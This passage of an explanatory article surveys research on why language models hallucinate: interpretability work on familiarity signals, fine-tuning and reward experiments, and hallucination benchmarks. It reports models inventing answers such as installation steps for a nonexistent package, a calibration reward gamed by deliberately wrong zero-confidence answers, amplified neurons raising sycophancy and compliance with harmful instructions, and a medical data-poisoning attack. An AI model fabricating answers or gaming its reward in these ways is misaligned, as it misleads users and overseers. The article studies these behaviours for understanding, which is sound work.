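The theorems don't give an error rate for ChatGPT, Gemini or any other product. Using the singleton bound requires knowing how many facts of a given kind appear only once in the training data, and Das and Srivastava point out that this data is rarely available for commercial models. It also requires knowing the δ of the finished product, after post-training has changed its calibration.

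The birthday theorem also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. If people use chatbots mainly for things they can't easily find elsewhere, they will ask about obscure subjects more often than the training text discusses them, and the error rate could be well above the singleton rate. Retrieval lowers the error rate by supplying facts that the model never stored, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that if a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours an invented answer over "I don't know".

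The proofs also treat all errors alike. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely made up, and a false drug dose counts the same as a false film title. The singleton rate also has no bearing on misreported sources. For example, how often Illingworth's poetry article appeared in the training data would not explain why Claude's summary of it contained a number that was not in the article.

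## What researchers see inside a model that is about to invent an answer

Researchers can also study what a model computes just before it invents an answer, which none of these theorems describes. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can record and change every number it computes. In many models, researchers have found a signal that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, and it often appears before the model writes the first word of its answer. The signal can affect whether the model answers, but a model can still invent an answer when the signal marks the subject as unfamiliar.

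### Tools for reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer updates. Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google lets anyone download, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in the list. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers, which can be strong or weak in a given state.

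The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect internal states h from many true and false answers and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for false answers and low for true ones. They usually report the probe's success as an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random false answer above a random true one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. They can avoid this by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of the model's internal states from a few patterns, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these patterns, called features, match something a person can name, such as a place or a mood. Circuit tracing then estimates how features strengthen or weaken one another as the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

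Researchers test the explanations these tools suggest by changing the model's internal state h while it is running. They add a multiple α of a direction d, giving h + αd, and see whether the output changes.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then searched for features inside the models that were active for one group but not the other.

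The researchers found some features that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown ones, and the best features worked across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline almost every question about unfamiliar items. It even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born, a question it had answered correctly before. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. The model normally replied that it had no access to details such as the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but with the feature strengthened it gave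 the date 1 August 1994.

Attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another, are part of the mechanism. Some heads in the later layers carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads drew less on the name when the "unknown" feature was strong.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. The effects were weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers intervened strongly, adding a vector about twice as large as the model's internal state, so the features may have less effect in ordinary use.

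### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, traced how those features interacted, and tested the results on the original.

One of the researchers' examples is Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining rewards. When they asked the assistant which sport he plays, its reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him.

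The tracing suggests that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. The assistant therefore declines to answer unless something stops it from declining.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers checked this by strengthening the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a sport, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it claimed quite consistently that he plays chess. Weakening the same features during the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

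The mechanism can misfire on a half-familiar name. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

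The signal probably depends on whether a name is familiar, while the question requires a particular title. A familiar name switches off the default refusal even if the model has stored none of the author's titles, and the model then produces a plausible one. This may help explain invented references, which the singleton bound does not account for.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and this account rests on a few examples chosen from those successes. Unexpectedly, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other tests needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and the team concludes that it has found "only a part of the story".

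### Neurons that predict false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that very few neurons are enough to predict when a model will hallucinate. Neurons are the small units that make up each layer of a model, and even a small model has hundreds of thousands of them.

The team sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution, relative to its layer's total output, at the tokens that state the answer. They then fitted a classifier to these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". They made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any model.

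The table shows how often classifiers built on these neurons correctly judged whether an answer was a hallucination. The figures in brackets are for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Half of the test answers were hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | General knowledge | Biomedical questions | Questions about made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
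| Mistral Small 24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The neurons clearly carry information about whether an answer is wrong, although for Llama 3.1 8B the classifier did worse than guessing on questions about made-up things. "Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, so some of the errors may be falsehoods the model learned from its training text.

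Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers. They also became more likely to follow misleading text, abandon a right answer when the user doubted it, and obey harmful instructions. The trend reversed in places for some models. The team thinks the neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one way of complying with a request for one. This is plausible, but the four tests did not measure how often a model invents answers to ordinary factual questions.

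In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether such neurons work across subjects. They trained classifiers on six subjects in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. Some did much worse than chance on a new subject. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so its predictions there were mostly backwards.

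The paper concludes that different subjects involve different neurons, but its subjects are also different kinds of task. The financial test asks for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code test asks whether a program has a security flaw. A model that gets these wrong has made a bad judgement rather than invented a fact. The other result is stronger evidence against the idea of a hallucination switch. In three models, silencing the neurons or tripling their activity changed the rate of wrong answers by less than one percentage point.

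Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, followed in September with a five-step check on two 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. They confirmed the prediction result on three sets of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97. They doubt that the selected neurons are special, because when two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily. In one of the models, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were highly correlated with a neuron outside the selection.

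Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets of neurons that overlapped only moderately. With a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices ranked near the top. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. Yet classifiers trained on one question set worked on the others, which suggests that the information is spread across many neurons and that each selection is a sample of them. This result also supports the view that the poor transfer in April had much to do with the change of task.

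Finally, Cavus and colleagues silenced the neurons. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, which they take as confirmation that the neurons influence behaviour. This is weak evidence, because silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, more than half of the same drop. Their scoring also counts a refusal as wrong, so the model could have refused more often rather than given more false answers.

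### When the signal does not control the answer

The best evidence that models fail to use information they have comes from unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

Before the model writes anything, every possible first token has a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The researchers took the highest-scoring token that would begin an ordinary answer and the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention:

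margin = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In one example, the question had no answer, but the margin was +3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models did next.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions and distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to the order in which parts of the model act. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the later components reduced false answers but also made the models decline more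 questions they could have answered.

A small separate classifier that read these components made the right choice between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. It also declined fewer answerable questions, 13% instead of 32%. The models therefore already contained the information needed for better decisions. The gain was smaller, about 7 points, on two question sets that the classifier had not seen in training. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

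Finding a signal also doesn't guarantee that researchers can use it to control the model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated real names from invented ones inside Gemma 2 2B. But adding the direction that best separated the two made the model decline less often and invent more, and strengthening an "unknown name" feature up to fifty times did not increase refusals.

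This seems to contradict the near-total refusals Ferrando found in the same model. One possible reason is that the later study used a feature in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch facts about a name, while Ferrando's best features were in the middle layers. The perfect separation is also less impressive because many of the names were obviously invented, such as the country "Norlandia". A measurement before the first layer already identified 83% of the names correctly.

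### Errors that look like knowledge

Some false answers produce very little warning signal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguished two cases in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model may guess "Portland" to complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" because it has no information about her. It may also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text often links him with that city.

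To sort false answers into these groups, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to a learned association. Otherwise, they counted it as a guess. For Llama 3 8B, detectors reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on association errors. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions that had led to guesses, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but when they trained it on questions that had led to association errors, it declined only 33% of those.

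Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. This fits Guo and Li's theorem about confident errors. Only 16% of the errors in the Llama test came from association, but the share was about 29% for the most popular subjects, so these errors may matter more in everyday use than the overall figure suggests.

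### Longer answers and larger models

Most of these experiments used small models and questions with short answers. Outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial systems, whose internal states the companies keep private, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues came closer to ordinary use in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which tested probes on long answers from models of up to 70 billion parameters. Another AI system, Claude 4 Sonnet, searched the web to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels.

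On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a probe that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, the better probe caught about 70% of the invented ones. In an answer with 100 items, 20 of them invented, it would catch about 14 of the inventions and wrongly flag 8 genuine items.

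Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by another. Part of what they detect must therefore be recognisable from the text, which complicates the idea that they detect a model's internal signal that it lacks the answer.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model and make it abstain when the risk looked high. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining made the remaining answers more reliable, but any meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones, a trade-off the team considers impractical for real products.

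## Experiments that make models invent more or less

Few people can strengthen a feature inside a model, but anyone can change the question, and developers can change the training text and the behaviour that training rewards. Researchers have varied each of these while holding other conditions as steady as they could, so that if the number of false answers changes, they have a good idea why. Someone who tests a public chatbot rarely knows why its answers have changed, because the company may have altered the model, its instructions and its search tool in the same week. To control conditions this closely, researchers have used artificial questions and, in the training experiments, models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

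### Changing the question

Models sometimes get a question wrong even though they can state every fact needed to answer it. Hu, Tong and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) with a test called TrapQA, released in July. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and picked the most similar pairs. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. Given the description and the two names, the models had to choose the right scientist without searching the web. The test has 2,925 questions.

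One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and was a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choice is between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. The last column of the table shows how many of each model's errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

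| Model | Reasoning setting | Error rate | Share of errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 53% |

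When asked about the two facts separately, the models got both wrong in at most 5.5% of the cases where they had erred, so complete ignorance explains few of the errors. When the researchers put both profiles into the prompt, six of the eight set-ups made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare two scientists, but they had trouble recalling the deciding fact when the question only alluded to it. The last column probably overstates what the models knew, because the separate questions were yes-or-no and a model that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. Gemini's low error rate is also hard to interpret, because Gemini wrote the questions.

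Hu and colleagues blame associations learned in pretraining, and illustrate the idea with a made-up question about Einstein and Enrico Fermi. It describes a university physicist whose work was important to the field but who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". That rules out Einstein. But training text links special relativity with Einstein constantly and very seldom discusses who did not formulate it. Their theorem says roughly that

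P(Einstein) / P(Fermi) ≥ (frequency of the Einstein association) / (frequency of the Fermi association)

provided that the model is at least as confident of "Einstein" under the first association as of "Fermi" under the second. If the first association is 1,000 times as common (a made-up figure), the model prefers the wrong man by at least 1,000 to 1.

The theorem gets this result by assuming that the wording of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the words "did not". If those words multiplied the odds in Fermi's favour by 5,000, the model would choose him by 5 to 1. The researchers couldn't count associations in the training data of commercial models, but they did check whether the models simply favoured famous names. The models were wrong less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2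 on its high setting was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise, and the other seven set-ups showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models are drawn to wrong answers by specific associations, such as between a person and a prize, rather than by fame. That fits the results, but they have not tested it directly.

These errors are hard to detect by sampling several answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing, because the model often repeated the same wrong name. A checker that had both profiles reached 0.99.

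A second part of TrapQA puts the deciding fact in the prompt. In the paper's example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday choices like this one, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

TrapQA's questions all have a right answer, but for *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as stated. They gave these to 17 downloadable models with up to 671 billion parameters. Some requests asked for something mathematically impossible, and others named software that doesn't exist. For example, one asked how to use "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a list of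 settings and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models answered as if the package existed. Such answers are a security risk, because an attacker can register an invented name and wait for developers to install it.

Overall, 54% of the responses contained invented code or claims and 31% were refusals. In the rest, the model found a legitimate way to help, such as correcting a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that did have a solution, so the low refusal rate did not come from a trade-off with usefulness. Of the hallucinations, 66% came with no caveat. In another 19%, the model warned that the thing might not exist or might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These last two figures are approximate, because the AI judge that labeled the hallucinations agreed with a human on only 67% of a small sample.

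Models invented code for 94% of requests that named a nonexistent npm package, but for only 14% of those that misspelled a real one. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematically impossible requests. The rate of invention for these fell from 84% among models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% among those of at least 80 billion. For nonexistent software, it fell only from 88% to 61%. The smaller models ran in a compressed form, which may account for part of the gap between sizes. The theory of arbitrary facts would predict that size helps less with nonexistent software, because a model can learn a rule that excludes impossible algorithms, but no rule determines which plausible package names somebody has registered.

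Dasu and colleagues also wrapped each request in one of ten framings. Those that presented the task as settled, routine work produced the most fabrication, 64% for "for our internal docs" and 63% for modernising a service. A casual question produced 44%, and a question from someone learning the language 43%. Framings that applied pressure fell in between, with 52% for a deadline and 56% for an instruction from a tech lead. However, each request appeared in only one framing, so the comparison is between different tasks as well as different wordings. The ranking held after adjusting for the type of task, but the 21-point gap between the documentation framing and the two questions has a wide margin of error, from 8 to 34 points. Sending every request in all ten framings would separate the effect of the wording from that of the task.

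### Changing the training data

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions with good answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned, and researchers had long suspected that imitating them teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sampled 170 answers from the model to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

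The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share of examples unknown and learned)

In a set where half the facts are unknown, learning that half should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% once the model had learned the whole set. The damage was far worse when all the facts were unknown. Accuracy on facts the model had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same interval. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

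The researchers also tried replacing each unknown answer with "I don't know". When trained to the end on the half-unknown set with these replacements, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell slightly, from 38.8% to 34.4% of all questions, while false answers fell from 61.2% to 21.2%.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that teaching a model new facts does more damage to what it already knows when the new names resemble real ones. They taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which countries various made-up places are in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 10.3 points with the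 name-like places and 2.1 with the codes. After a million facts, the losses were 39 points with the name-like places and at most 4 with the codes. Gekhman and colleagues had thought the model was picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, but that habit should have done equal damage in each case, because both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model.

The explanation is interference. The model's internal state for Bergadena resembles its state for Milan, so training it to put Bergadena in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. In the paper's simplified account of memory,

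change in the score of "Greece" for Milan = (size of the push towards "Greece") × (similarity of the two internal states)

and the model gets Milan wrong once the score for Greece overtakes the score for Italy. Names in which the researchers replaced one or two fragments with code did intermediate amounts of damage, in the order the account predicts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that points the same way: newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

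Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises the model if its probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. In a test with real facts, half of them new, the penalty cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. This source of error therefore looks fixable, at least in small models.

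These tests count errors about things the model once knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked at whole paragraphs, including ones about people the model knew little about. They split the answers in a fine-tuning set into single claims and checked which claims the pretrained model, Qwen 3 4B, could already recall. They then made three versions of the set, trained a model on each, and asked each one for biographies of 500 people. The number of unsupported claims below is calculated from their published percentages.

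| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 |

Removing every unknown claim from the training set cut unsupported statements by about 60% compared with the half-known version, but it also cut supported ones by more than a third. Most of the change came from the model refusing more often. All three training sets contained the same 302 examples of refusals, but only the set with no unknown claims produced a model that refused often. A likely reason is that this was the only set where the refusals matched what the model didn't know, so the model could learn when to refuse as well as how. Gekhman found a steady decline, but here going from half unknown to entirely unknown made hardly any difference.

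In a study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to the US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). *Data Poisoning* (2025), an article by the market-intelligence company AMPLYFI, reports that the amount was as low as 0.001% of the training data.

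In a training set of a trillion tokens, that share would be ten million tokens, enough to fill dozens of books. If all of it concerns one medical subject, it could outweigh much of the accurate text on that subject. The resulting errors are repeated falsehoods rather than hallucinations, but a model has no way to distinguish falsehoods planted on the web from honest mistakes. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, told NYU Langone, the hospital system where he works, that models "heavily rely on unverified training data". Planted falsehoods have also appeared in chatbots' answers outside the laboratory, including claims about the invented disease bixonimania.

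### Changing the reward

Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing on benchmarks, and it can do so more directly when used as a training reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If a correct answer scores +1 and anything else scores −1, an honest "I don't know" scores no better than an invented answer.

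*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this right-or-wrong reward with a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. Suppose that in a group of ten answers, three are right, five are wrong and two abstain. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the average is −0.4 and each abstention scores −1, which is below average. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.2 and each abstention scores 0, which is above average, so the model will abstain more often on such questions. If five answers were right and three wrong, the average would be +0.2 and abstention would become rarer. The three-way reward therefore favours abstention only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%.

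The table gives the average results on four sets of questions. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, false answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, from memory | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
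| Qwen 2.5 7B, with retrieval | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |

The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy every time and almost eliminated abstention. When the models answered from memory, it also increased false answers by about 10 points. The three-way reward cut false answers by well over half, mostly by making the models answer less. They abstained selectively. When Llama answered from memory, it was right in 38% of its attempts before training and in 60% afterwards. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. A user who can check answers easily might prefer the version that gets 37% right to the one that gets 31% right and abstains on half the questions.

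Training with right-or-wrong rewards doesn't always stop models from declining to answer. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. Asked for 500 biographies, it refused 9 times after fine-tuning, 200 times after training on preferred answers, and 229 times after a last stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One possible reason this differs from Wei and colleagues' result is that they trained on factual questions, where a lucky guess earns a reward. Rewards for other kinds of task may not reduce refusals about obscure people.

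Another approach lets the model answer but rewards it for stating how likely the answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper from a team at MIT, introduced a version of this that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out as

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². If p is 0.3, a model that states 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, and one that claims certainty earns −0.4. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on kinds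 of question outside the training set.

If the reward drops the first c, the credit for correct answers, it depends only on how well confidence matches correctness. A model can then get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way got 0% of medium-difficulty questions right with nearly perfect calibration. When the reward included credit for correctness, the same model got 63% right, and its stated confidence was off by about 4 points on average.

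Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one brings back a milder version of the problem, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. With a reward of 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, an honest answer has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is better. The squared penalty never exceeds 1, so it gives deliberately wrong answers no such advantage. Newer work keeps the squared penalty and looks for better estimates of confidence. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, before it answers.

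None of these confidence rewards teaches a model to abstain. The average reward, p², is above zero for any answer with some chance of being right, so even a wild guess earns more on average than "I don't know", which earns 0 at best. The model keeps giving false answers, but with low confidence scores. Those scores help only if the product shows them to the user or withholds answers that score below some threshold.

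## Benchmarks that count invented answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing a model. Anyone with an account can run one on the leading commercial models and count the wrong answers. News reports often quote the result as the model's "hallucination rate", but every model has more than one. Published rates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, range from about 1% to 81%.

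### Several rates for one model

The rates differ partly because the tests set different tasks. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests recall by having the model answer obscure questions from memory. Other tests supply documents and check whether the model sticks to them. In Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, for example, legal work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

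A third kind of test looks at longer exchanges. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) had models answer three questions in a row and cite a source for each factual claim. OpenAI has also published results for short factual questions, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, and for real users' conversations, in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The table lists the results for GPT-5, although the exact version of the model varies by row.

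| Test | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience (2025) | Expert questions, from memory | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 81% |
| HalluHard | Three-turn conversations with citations, from memory | Claims that the cited source does not support, and replies with invented code | 65% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, from memory | Wrong answers, apparently out of all questions | 49% |
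| ChatGPT traffic | Users' own questions, with web search | Incorrect claims, out of all claims | 4.5% |
| LongFact | Long answers on well-documented topics, from memory | Incorrect claims, out of all claims | about 1% |

The choice of denominator alone can nearly double a rate. GPT-5 answered 46% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, leaving 54 in every hundred that it got wrong or did not answer. If the 49% error rate covers all the questions, the model gave wrong answers to 49 of those 54, a rate of 91% by the measure used for AA-Omniscience.

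Fan and colleagues argue that tests of faithfulness to a document partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because a model told to use only the document fails if it adds a true fact from memory.

### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place.

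The model cannot search the web, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the reply. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it isn't certain counts as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, then

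accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50% in the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed. The hallucination rate excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between those figures is the share of wrong answers, 12% of all questions. The model failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

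Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, because its index would then be higher than 64 and it would displace one of the three Fable settings at the top of the ranking. With accuracy between 45% and about 66%, Carbon gives only one or two wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with Fable's 12, but at least 13 fewer right answers than Fable.

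Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, as in the index, Fable scores higher. Carbon overtakes it once the penalty passes a threshold somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5 times that credit, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. A lawyer checking a citation would probably set the penalty higher than that, and someone looking for ideas to check later might set it near zero.

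The table compares these two models with four from November 2025. Artificial Analysis published some of the figures, and the rest are calculated from those. The last column excludes partly correct replies.

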